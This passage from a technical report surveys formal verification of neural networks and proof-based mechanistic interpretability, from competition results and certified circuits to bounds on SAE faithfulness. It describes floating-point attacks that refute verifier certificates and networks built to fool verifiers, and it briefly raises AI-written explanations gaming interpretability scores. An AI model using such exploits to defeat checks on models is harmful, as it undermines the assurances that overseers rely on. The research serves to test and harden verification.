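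The 94% depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks, because nearly a third of the instances concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (the numbers that training sets). The results vary a lot between kinds of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Instances α,β-CROWN settled |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
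| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 labels | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify claims about it. Some of the claims about VGG-16, a large network, allow changes to only a single pixel. The transformer benchmark uses networks with only two or three layers and replaces layer normalisation with a simpler operation to make verification easier, but it excludes instances that a basic method could already prove.

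Networks that are easy to certify also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list results for networks trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. When the allowed change was 2 brightness levels out of 255, one network classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66% as both correct and robust. For a network trained for changes of 8 levels, the corresponding figures were 57% and 35%.

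Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty in the main track, for a wrong answer or for reporting a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The published totals combine the two. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955 penalties, and its author reports a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The winner had one penalty, on a benchmark whose makers had deliberately included counterexamples that standard searches miss.

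On most benchmarks nobody knows the right answers, so a false "verified" is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This could be a real advance or an error. The benchmark's makers had already removed most instances where a search could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that its transformer results are wrong.

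### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers assume exact real numbers, while the running network uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, and rounds after almost every operation.

Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Project slides from the car-parts maker Continental (2026) give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 + 1. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again, because the exact result is halfway between two numbers the format can represent and rounds down. The same happens when the second 1 is added. Adding the two 1s first gives the correct total, 2⁵³ + 2. A CPU and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in different orders, so the same weights can define slightly different networks on different machines.

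Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this gap to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They took an image that MIPVerify had certified and darkened it until the certificate only just held. They then used the verifier itself to find the image in *X* that came closest to changing the label. Finally, they randomly changed that image by around one part in five million, staying inside *X*, until rounding error made the real program change the label. This produced a pair of images that refuted the certificate. Different implementations of the same network needed different images.

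The attacker can do more if they also supply the network. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) constructs networks whose computed robustness differs from their actual robustness. The attacker could use such a network to fool a company that accepts outside models based on a certificate.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests whether a cautious enough verifier can absorb small floating-point errors. The paper uses a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant *L*, which limits how fast the winning label's lead can shrink as the input moves. If the lead is 3, *L* is 5 and the input moves by at most 0.3, the lead falls by at most 1.5, so the label cannot change. Because *L*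 covers the worst case over all inputs, it usually overstates how far the lead will fall.

For ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes smaller than about two millionths. At the distances people normally use, Murray's search found no counterexample for any certified test image. Murray then altered a network that classifies handwritten digits so that it adds a million to every value in its last hidden layer and cancels the effect in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the addition causes rounding errors that remain after the cancellation. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 out of 10,000. For 24 of those certified images, Murray found a nearby image that the running network labelled differently.

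The certifier's proof is valid, but it assumes exact real-number arithmetic, which the running network does not use. This false assumption is much like the error in CompCert's model of the PowerPC.

Murray repaired the method by adding a bound on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in *X*, and proved the theory in Rocq. The new certifier rejects every certificate that the attacks refuted. On the original digit network, the certified share falls only slightly, from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10 it falls from 46.12% to 18.90%, or to 32.95% with measurements from a more precise run of the network. The theory covers plain feed-forward networks with activations such as ReLU, but not transformers. The program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

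General-purpose program verifiers can also check the network's C code, including rounding, but so far they do not scale well. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the verifier ESBMC in its best configuration gave 162 correct verdicts on 912 tasks and no wrong ones. It ran out of time or memory on the other 750. Another verifier, CBMC, gave 371 correct verdicts and 121 wrong ones in the same configuration.

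According to Murray, α,β-CROWN and several of its main competitors still assume real arithmetic. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is an exception when it runs on a CPU. The competition has tightened its rules, however. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification by a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right. Now the input must lie exactly in *X*, and a counterexample counts against another tool's "verified" result only if a fixed reference program reproduces the forbidden output exactly.

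### Verifiers that emit proofs

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "verified" answer gives the user nothing to run. That answer comes from a large program written for speed. Verifying the program directly would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Instead, the program can write down a proof for a small program to check, as Lean does for tactics and CompCert does for register assignment.

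*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added this ability to a verifier called Marabou. Its proofs are trees in which each branch fixes whether some neuron is on or off. For the claim that *y* stays below 1.5 in the two-neuron network, the tree has two branches:

- If *x* ≥ 0, then *y* = *x*. A forbidden output would need 1.5 ≤ *x*, but *x* ≤ 1. Adding the two inequalities gives 1.5 ≤ 1.
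- If *x* ≤ 0, then *y* = −*x*. A forbidden output would need 1.5 ≤ −*x*, but −*x* ≤ 1. The sum is again 1.5 ≤ 1.

If no numbers satisfy a set of linear inequalities, the Farkas lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of them is an obvious falsehood. The verifier, Marabou, has the harder task of finding the weights, while the checker only has to multiply and add. If rounding error led Marabou to a wrong conclusion, the check fails at that branch and the user gets a warning.

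The checker can have bugs too. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) moved Marabou's original C++ checker to Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them, and replaced floating-point numbers with exact arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) proved the Farkas lemma and verified its use in the checker. It describes the result as the first checker of its kind with a certified core.

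Proofs can become very large. A counterexample is always short, but proving that every "verified" answer has a short proof would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks proofs by deleting intermediate results that the verifier stored but never needed. The fastest verifiers also replace the network with a simpler one that covers all its behaviour, a step that proof-producing verifiers did not support. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving separately that the simpler network is safe and that it covers the original. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, and its organisers call this a longer-term goal. Users still have to trust the verifier's code for most of the "verified" answers in the competition.

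Exact arithmetic in the checker removes rounding errors from the proof, but the proof may still describe an idealized network that computes without rounding. A certificate for the network as it actually runs also needs a bound on the network's rounding error, like the one Murray added.

### What a certificate covers

If a verified checker accepts a proof that accounts for rounding, the certificate establishes a fact about the input-output function of one network on one set of inputs. If someone trains the network further, they need a new certificate.

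A robustness certificate does not explain how the network works. The formula *y* = 2·ReLU(*x*) − *x* also computes the absolute value of *x*, with one neuron instead of two, and it satisfies the same claims about *y*. ReluSplitter, a tool behind one of the VNN-COMP benchmarks, similarly rewrites a network's neurons to make the proof harder without changing the outputs. To certify something about a mechanism, researchers have to write parts of the mechanism into the claim, as some now do with circuits and SAEs.

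The certificate also cannot show that *X* contains the inputs that matter, though in some cases *X* clearly does. For example, one VNN-COMP benchmark uses control systems described by two to six numbers, and *X* is the full range in which the system operates.

A suitable *X* is harder to define for language. Part of the sentence-classifier benchmark tests whether a network recognises that a user wants to know if they are talking to a machine. It includes variants of such questions, generated by adding typos, changing words and rephrasing. A separate language model converted each variant into a list of numbers, and *X* is the smallest box that contains the lists for one question. The box may exclude rephrasings that nobody generated, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. α,β-CROWN settled every box in the benchmark, but measuring how often the classifier recognises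 the question when real users ask it requires a sample of what they type.

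## Turning an explanation into a proof of accuracy: the Max-of-K transformers

A robustness certificate usually covers the inputs close to a given input, and a verifier can produce it without any account of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs, using an explanation of its mechanism to make the proof computationally practical. They also proposed using such proofs to grade explanations. A short proof with a good bound is evidence that the explanation behind it captures something real about the network.

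### The task and the two parts of the proof

The task is to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. For example, the right answer for 40, 62, 3, 0 is 62. The model is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, which on average get 99.92% of all possible sequences right.

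Each theorem states that a particular model's accuracy is at least some number *b*. Its proof has two parts:

- A general argument, *Q*, shows that a computation *C* never overestimates accuracy. For all weights *W* that a model of this kind could have, *C*(*W*) ≤ accuracy(*W*).
- A run of *C* on the trained model's weights returns *b*.

The simplest *C* runs the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences and counts the right answers. *Q* is then trivial and *b* is the exact accuracy. This brute-force proof takes about a minute when K is 4, but for K = 20 it would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took.

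The theorem needs almost no measured premises. The weights are fixed, the list of inputs is finite, "largest" has an exact definition, and the researchers stipulate that every sequence is equally likely. The explanation of the model helps people design *C* but isn't a premise, so if it is wrong, *C* returns a weak bound instead of a false one. Similarly, a bad guess by a Lean tactic doesn't produce a false theorem.

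But no kernel checked these proofs. In *40*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Gross told Filan (2025) that *C* is a function in PyTorch (a standard library for neural networks) and *Q* is a "pen and paper" argument, though both could go into a proof assistant. The trusted base therefore includes the written argument, the PyTorch code and the match between them. It also includes rounding, since *Q* is about real numbers and *C* runs in floating point. Gross and colleagues outline how to bound the difference but leave doing so to future work.

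Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), slides from a talk on the project, contains an error of the kind that informal checking can miss. The slides reproduce some of the code, with its guarantees written as comments. One comment describes the guarantee as a lower bound on how far a wrong answer's score exceeds the right answer's. The argument requires an upper bound, because the model is certain to be right only if the largest possible excess is negative. The code correctly takes the largest value, so only the comment is wrong. In Lean the guarantee would have been a formal statement, and the next step of the proof would have failed.

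### How the circuits shorten the proof

Researchers split an attention head into two circuits. The query-key (QK) circuit sets how much weight the last position gives to each token. The output-value (OV) circuit sets what each token then adds to the scores of the 64 possible answers. A direct path also runs from the last token to the output without passing through the head.

Gross and colleagues found a simple mechanism in the trained models. The QK circuit gives larger numbers more attention weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, almost regardless of the last token. The OV circuit copies each token by mostly raising that token's own score. Position and the direct path matter little. For the input 40, 62, 3, 0, nearly all the weight goes to 62, and the head copies it to the output. Near-ties are harder because the weight is more evenly spread. In 62, 61, 61, 61, the 62 gets only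 about 53% of it.

This structure allows *C* to cover many sequences with one check. Ignore position for the moment, and fix the largest number, the last token and one wrong answer. Let *w*(*t*) be the weight of token *t* before the head rescales the weights to sum to 1. Let *v*(*t*) be how much more *t* adds to the wrong answer than to the right one, and let *c* be the direct path's contribution to the same difference. The wrong answer loses if

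*c* + Σ *w*(*t*)*v*(*t*) / Σ *w*(*t*) < 0,

where both sums run over the four tokens. Multiplying by Σ *w*(*t*), which is positive, gives

Σ *g*(*t*) < 0, where *g*(*t*) = *w*(*t*)(*v*(*t*) + *c*).

Now suppose *C* has already checked two sequences that end in 0 and have 62 as their largest number, one with two 40s and one with two 3s:

*g*(62) + *g*(0) + 2*g*(40) < 0
*g*(62) + *g*(0) + 2*g*(3) < 0

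Averaging these inequalities gives *g*(62) + *g*(0) + *g*(40) + *g*(3) < 0, so the wrong answer also scores below the correct one on 40, 62, 3, 0, and *C* never has to check that sequence. It only has to check sequences made of the largest number, the last token and copies of one other number. To account for the effect of position, it assumes the worst ordering.

This leaves 1,048,576 cases, according to *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, an earlier set of slides by Gross. *C* can also compute the tables behind *w*, *v* and *c* once and reuse them. Altogether, the number of operations falls from about 2⁴⁷ to 2²⁵, or 34 million, and the proof still guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average across the 151 models. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. On models trained for K = 20, it guarantees 88.4%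 accuracy in under two minutes.

Running *C* inside Lean looks feasible, because its 34 million operations are less than three times what the SAE encoder described earlier needs for one token. Lean would also need guaranteed bounds on the exponentials that the head uses to compute its weights.

### Cheaper proofs and weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants that need less compute. These variants avoid considering three tokens at once by assuming the worst about one of them, which can lose useful information. Suppose one part of a model adds 5 to the right answer's score whenever the largest number is even, and another part subtracts 5 in the same cases. The total effect is always zero, but a proof that bounds each part separately has to allow for a loss of 5. The "mean+diff" trick moves the average effect of one part into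 the other before taking the worst case. It doubles the accuracy the sub-cubic proof guarantees, with about the same compute.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, mean of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplified QK circuit and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
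| The same, without multiplying out their matrices | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The strategies in the last two rows replace parts of the model with simple approximations and bound the error. The computation they require grows more slowly with model size, but for a model of this size they require almost as much as the sub-cubic proof.

Gross and colleagues treat the length of a proof as a measure of understanding. A proof that uses no knowledge of the model has to check the inputs one by one, so a shorter proof must exploit some structure. The tightness of the bound then measures how faithful the explanation is. Their results partly support this. Among the strategies that replace the QK circuit with its single strongest pattern, bounds tended to be tighter for models in which that pattern was more dominant. Across all strategies the trend reverses, because the proofs that use the most mechanism are also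 the shortest, which makes their bounds looser. Tightness is therefore a fair way to compare explanations only when their proofs are about the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical study of how to judge interpretability research, counts it as an advantage that the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

If the aim is only to know a model's average accuracy, random testing is better. Running 10,000 random sequences would give the accuracy to within 2.7 percentage points, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and it would work equally well for K = 20. When Filan raised sampling as an alternative, Gross gave two reasons to want proofs anyway. The first is that a proof handles every edge case. This has limited force here, because the cubic proof leaves almost 5% of sequences uncertified while the models fail on only 0.08%, so all the real failures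 could be in the uncertified part. The second reason is more convincing. If an AI system writes explanations of another model, people need a score that the system can't raise with explanations that merely sound good, and a proved bound provides one.

### Small errors that compound

The greatest obstacle to shorter proofs was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless error. The QK circuit's table of scores is the product of four matrices. Each matrix consists of a few strong patterns plus a small remainder that looks like noise. *C* can multiply the strong patterns with little computation, but it also has to bound the product of the remainders, preferably without multiplying them out.

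Each entry of that product is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, because the model represents a token with 32 numbers and each of the three multiplications sums over all of them. If every number in the remainders were 1 or −1 at random, most terms would cancel, and a typical entry would be about 181 in size, the square root of 32,768. But randomness can't be assumed in a proof, and a bound based only on the sizes of the numbers has to allow for an entry of 32,768.

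For one trained model, Gross and colleagues compared several bounds on how much the remainders can favour one token over another. A token's score rises by about 7 on the same scale when its number goes up by one, so dividing a bound by 7 gives roughly the largest lead the remainders could cancel.

| How to bound the error | Bound | Lead it could cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 steps |
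| Multiply out some of the matrices and bound the rest row by row | 5.67 | 0.8 steps |
| Multiply everything out, then take the most the result can stretch a vector | 10.7 | 1.5 steps |
| Find the most each matrix can stretch a vector, and multiply the four figures | 43 | 6 steps |
| Bound row by row through all four matrices | 97 | 14 steps |
| Multiply the matrices' overall sizes (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 | 390 steps |

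All of these bounds are valid for the same remainders. With a bound of 97, the proof can't show that 62 gets more weight than 50, although 62 actually gets millions of times more. Only about 40% of sequences have a gap of 14 or more between the largest number and the next smaller number, and the strategy that bounds the QK circuit this way guarantees 32% accuracy. A bound of 2,732 is too large to prove anything, since the numbers span only 63 steps.

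In this model *C* could multiply the matrices together, which would take about 230,000 multiplications. Gross agreed with Filan that this would be feasible even in large networks if nothing came between the matrices. But an MLP puts a nonlinear function between them, so they no longer reduce to a single product. *C* would have to account for how the function behaves in each case, which can take as much computation as running the model on every input. Gross was advising projects that retrain networks to suppress the noise. Another option is to sample entries at random and accept a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

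### What the bound leaves open about the mechanism

The theorem, "This model is right on at least 95% of sequences," does not mention attention and could be just as true of a model that finds the largest number in some other way. The brute-force proof gives a better bound with no explanation at all. Any evidence about the mechanism has to come from how the short proof works.

That evidence is real but limited. To certify a sequence with little computation, *C* has to establish from the weights that the contribution of the largest number outweighs everything else. But according to Gross, the cubic proof relies only on the insight that the model gets its answer by attending to a single token. The more detailed claim, that one "size" pattern drives the QK circuit, is used only in the proofs that need less computation and give weaker bounds. The researchers found no such shortcut for bounding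 the OV circuit and had to multiply out the matrices, which they take as a sign that they do not fully understand how the model copies.

A good bound also doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that would work, or what would happen if someone edited the model. The claim that a model "uses" a mechanism usually implies something about the effects of such edits.

### Permutations: testing rival explanations

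*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to small networks whose workings researchers disagreed about. The networks learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, which gives 14,400 possible inputs. According to one earlier paper, such networks multiply matrices that represent the rearrangements. According to another, their neurons respond to certain subsets of rearrangements, called cosets. Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation that combined elements of both.

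They turned an explanation into a bound by building an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. A program computes the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above any other, and a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than the limit, the real network must be right too. The deduction is as simple as the one in `flips`, but here the program derives both numbers from the weights. Under the new explanation, the idealised network is so symmetrical that a single run gives its margin for all 14,400 inputs.

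Of 100 trained networks, 45 received a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. The guarantee was zero for about half the networks, and these failed proofs revealed that many of those networks departed from the explanation in ways the researchers had not noticed.

The coset explanation gave a guarantee of zero for every network, which doesn't refute it. Its observations about individual neurons are correct, but it leaves too much unspecified to support a bound. Turning an informal explanation into a program also involves choices, and different choices might have given a better bound. Wu and colleagues conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, whereas a poor one is only weak evidence against it.

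They also repeated the intervention experiments earlier researchers had used to test the coset explanation. The results supported the coset explanation even on a network for which it could not be true. In this case, the proofs were better than interventions at distinguishing a complete explanation from an incomplete one.

### Modular addition

The Max-of-K models have no MLP, which is the hardest part of a typical transformer to analyze. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that do have one. These models add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles and that the MLP doubles the angles, but they had to run the MLP on every input to confirm the doubling.

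Yip and colleagues explained how the MLP does it. Its neurons together approximate the area under a curve, and each neuron contributes one thin rectangle. For an angle *s* that encodes the sum of the inputs and an angle *u* that encodes a candidate answer, the area is

∫ ReLU(cos(*s* + *φ*)) cos(*u* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(2*s* − *u*),

where *φ* runs over a full circle. The right-hand side is largest when *u* equals 2*s*, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

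This explanation gives a bound that takes little compute. The linear half of ReLU is easy to handle separately. For the other half, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so a rectangle's width and position limit its error. Adding up these limits takes one pass over the neurons and gives a bound that holds for all inputs. In the main model, the proven bounds on relative error ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency, where a bound of 1 would be worthless. The true errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. Much of the gap again comes from ignoring cancellation. A rectangle that is too high on one side of its centre is usually too low on the other, but the bound adds the sizes of the two errors instead of letting them offset each other.

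The result shows that the MLP roughly computes the integral, but it doesn't guarantee the whole model's accuracy. It also doesn't apply to every network, because the explanation requires every neuron to have matching input and output frequencies. Of 151 trained models, 100 met this requirement.

More recent theorems about modular addition cover different cases. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from square and cosine waves almost surely reach perfect accuracy as their width goes to infinity. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) includes a bound for networks that learn from randomly drawn examples. *C* works directly on the weights of one finished network, so it makes no assumption about width or training.

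### Plans for larger models

For larger models, Gross described to Filan a project based on crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of all layers at once. The proof would first compute the accuracy the model would have if the crosscoder described it perfectly. It would then bound the crosscoder's reconstruction error and follow that error through the layers, much as interval arithmetic does.

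The plan is to do this for each feature and then bound how much pairs of features interact, because doing it separately for every input would save no computation. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and the proof would need roughly one run of the model for each. If three or more features interact strongly somewhere in the model, the proof has to examine larger groups there, which takes more computation.

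Gross said in March 2025 that nothing so far looked like a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. The Topos Institute slides list noise and computation that grows exponentially with the number of layers among the unsolved problems. Gross and colleagues add that the approach can scale only if interpretability does, because *C* depends on a faithful explanation.

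## Guaranteed bounds for circuits and replacement networks

Gross's plan for larger models needs a proved bound on how far a crosscoder's reconstruction can be from the model's real activations. Crosscoders, SAEs and transcoders are replacement networks, which are interpretable networks that stand in for part of a model and that researchers use to explain it. A neural network verifier can compute such a bound. Researchers join two networks into one that outputs the difference between them, and the verifier can then bound that difference over a whole set of inputs. In 2026, researchers used this method on circuits and replacement networks.

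### Three guarantees for a circuit

To test a circuit, researchers usually fix all activations outside it at values such as zero or a dataset average. They accept the circuit if its outputs stay close to the full network's on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier instead of a sample and defines guarantees of input robustness, patching robustness and minimality.

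Input robustness means that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance *δ* of the network's output on every input close to some chosen images. Patching robustness keeps the image fixed and varies the activations outside the circuit. The circuit's output must stay within *δ* of the network's output for any activations the rest of the network could produce on a nearby image. This answers a common objection to setting those activations to zero, which is that they may never all be zero in an ordinary run.

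A minimal circuit contains nothing superfluous, but there are several ways to define this. Hadad and colleagues illustrate four of them with a toy network that has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute

*v*₁ = *x*₂, *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁, *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, *v*₆ = 0,

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two arguments is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕. The duplicates cancel, so the output is *x*₂.

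| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is a component whose removal breaks the circuit | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, *v*₄, *v*₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks it | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | *v*₁ |

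The last two circuits share no components, yet both compute the network's output exactly. So even a proof that a circuit has no unnecessary components doesn't show that it is the only explanation.

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and try removing each component in turn. After each removal, they run the verifier α,β-CROWN on a combined network that contains the original network and the remaining circuit side by side. If the verifier can certify that the outputs of the two stay within *δ* of each other, the component stays out.

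This search can stop too early. From *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ it cannot remove anything, although removing *v*₂ and *v*₃ together would work. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, and they give conditions that ensure this. One condition is that any activations possible in one part of the network can occur together with any activations possible in another. Taken literally, this condition cannot hold in a network with two hidden layers unless the second layer's activations never change, because the first layer's activations determine them. The theorem is valid, but its conditions fail for the layered networks in the experiments. The robustness certificates do not depend on this condition.

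### Certified circuits and sampled circuits

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on four small image networks, dividing each into 8 to 72 components (neurons or image filters). Each circuit had to match the network on three images. The certified circuits also had to match it on every image whose pixels each differed from those of one of the three by no more than a set limit, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.015 depending on the network.

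| Network's task | Components | Mean size, sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that were robust | Mean size, certified circuits | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

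All the certified circuits are robust by construction, because the search rejects any removal that the verifier cannot certify. The informative results are that most sampled circuits fail on inputs very close to the images used to find them, and that a guarantee adds only about one to three components. The results for patching robustness are similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by replacing removed components with zeros or averages passed, and the certified circuits were about the same size as these. For the photo network, the verifier ran out of time on 31% of those checks, which the percentages exclude.

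How much a certificate guarantees depends on the tolerance. For the classifiers, the main experiments compared only the correct label's score in the circuit and in the network, and allowed a difference of 2 points, or 5 for traffic signs. A certified circuit could therefore choose a different label from the network. In another test on handwritten digits, the correct label had to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. Certified circuits then averaged 12.0 neurons and sampled circuits 5.2, though 73% of the sampled circuits were also robust.

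In one run of the minimality experiment, the procedure removed every component because an empty circuit met the formal criterion. Hadad and colleagues excluded that case, but it shows that a certificate can be correct even when the circuit explains nothing.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the discovery method returns the same circuit after limited edits to its dataset. This addresses a real weakness of circuit discovery, but a method could still return the same wrong circuit every time.

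### A circuit built to be verified

The networks in those experiments classify images or steer an aircraft. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, checks circuits in language models, starting with a transformer of about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It has two tasks, closing a quotation with the matching mark and closing a bracket with the matching type. Each task has only 128 possible inputs. For both circuits, Somani verified four claims:

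- The circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program on every input.
- Changing irrelevant parts of the input does not change the choice.
- Every connection in the circuit is necessary for at least one input.
- No small change to the final residual stream changes the choice.

Running the circuit on every input could settle the first three claims, because the list of inputs is finite. The fourth covers infinitely many activations, so it needs a proof. That proof is simple if the model has no final normalisation step. Suppose the correct token's logit exceeds another token's by *m*, and let *u* be the difference between the two tokens' output weights. If every coordinate of the residual stream changes by at most *ε*, the lead shrinks by at most *ε* times the sum of the absolute values in *u*. With *ε* = 0.01 and a sum of 200, a lead of 3 can fall no lower than 1.

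For a model the size of GPT-2, this direct approach failed for two reasons. The first was that the circuits Somani discovered were not exact. One bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A second was right on 255 of 256. A third was right on all 512 new prompts, but it contained all 144 of the model's attention heads. A quote circuit with 17 connections missed one prompt out of 512. A single exception refutes a claim about every prompt, even when the error rate would be excellent in most experiments.

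The second reason was that an attention head multiplies numbers that all depend on the input. When the input is unknown, the formulas contain products of unknowns, so methods for linear inequalities no longer apply. In a model that represents each token with 768 numbers, the formulas became too hard for the solver.

Somani therefore changed the model, starting from a GPT-2-sized network with activation and attention functions that are easier to encode. Somani removed its layer normalisation, which raised its loss by only 0.0087, and replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short programs that select positions by rule. Further training adjusted only the parts that read the programs' results. The final quote circuit has three connections, which run from the token embeddings to the first MLP, then to one programmed head, and then to the output. All four claims hold for this circuit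 on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The check uses exact fractions and takes 67 seconds.

This proof is about a circuit that Somani built, and Somani states that it does not verify the unmodified model. The third claim also concerns only the circuit in isolation, and a connection that is necessary there can be almost irrelevant to the full model. When Somani deleted both programmed heads from the full model, the model still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because it has a backup route.

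Exact checking was more informative when it refuted an explanation. In another experiment, Somani proposed a short program as a description of an existing quote circuit. The program agreed with every example in the dataset, but the solver found a three-token input on which the program and the circuit differed. The input was a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, for which the circuit chose a single quotation mark and the program chose a double one.

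### Delta-equivalence and the difference network

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) leave the language model unchanged and ask how closely a replacement network matches it. They study published SAEs and transcoders for five open models, from GPT-2 to a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

Their first experiment tests whether the most active features survive a paraphrase. For each sentence, they made minor paraphrases by replacing one word with a synonym, and major ones by having a language model rewrite the sentence. They recorded the model's activations at one target word and drew the smallest box that contained them. Then they searched the box for the activation at which the top 20 features differed most from the original ones. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features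 in both lists. If 10 of 20 features stay the same, the index is 10/30, or 0.33.

| Model | SAE, minor | SAE, major | Transcoder, minor | Transcoder, major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

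These figures are averages over layers. In the worst layer of GPT-2's SAE, the overlap was 0.27 for minor paraphrases (about eight features out of 20) and 0.05 for major ones (about two out of 20). The search looks for the worst point in the box, so the table does not show how much a typical synonym changes the features.

A high overlap would not be enough either. A replacement network that always activated the same 20 features would score a perfect 1 while ignoring the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the error. Let *H* be a set of activations at some layer. An SAE is *δ*-equivalent to the model on *H* if, for every activation *h* in *H* and every coordinate *i*,

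|*h*ᵢ − SAE(*h*)ᵢ| ≤ *δ*.

For a transcoder, the condition is |MLP(*h*)ᵢ − TC(*h*)ᵢ| ≤ *δ*. The replacement network is called faithful if *δ* is "sufficiently small", and the user decides how small that is.

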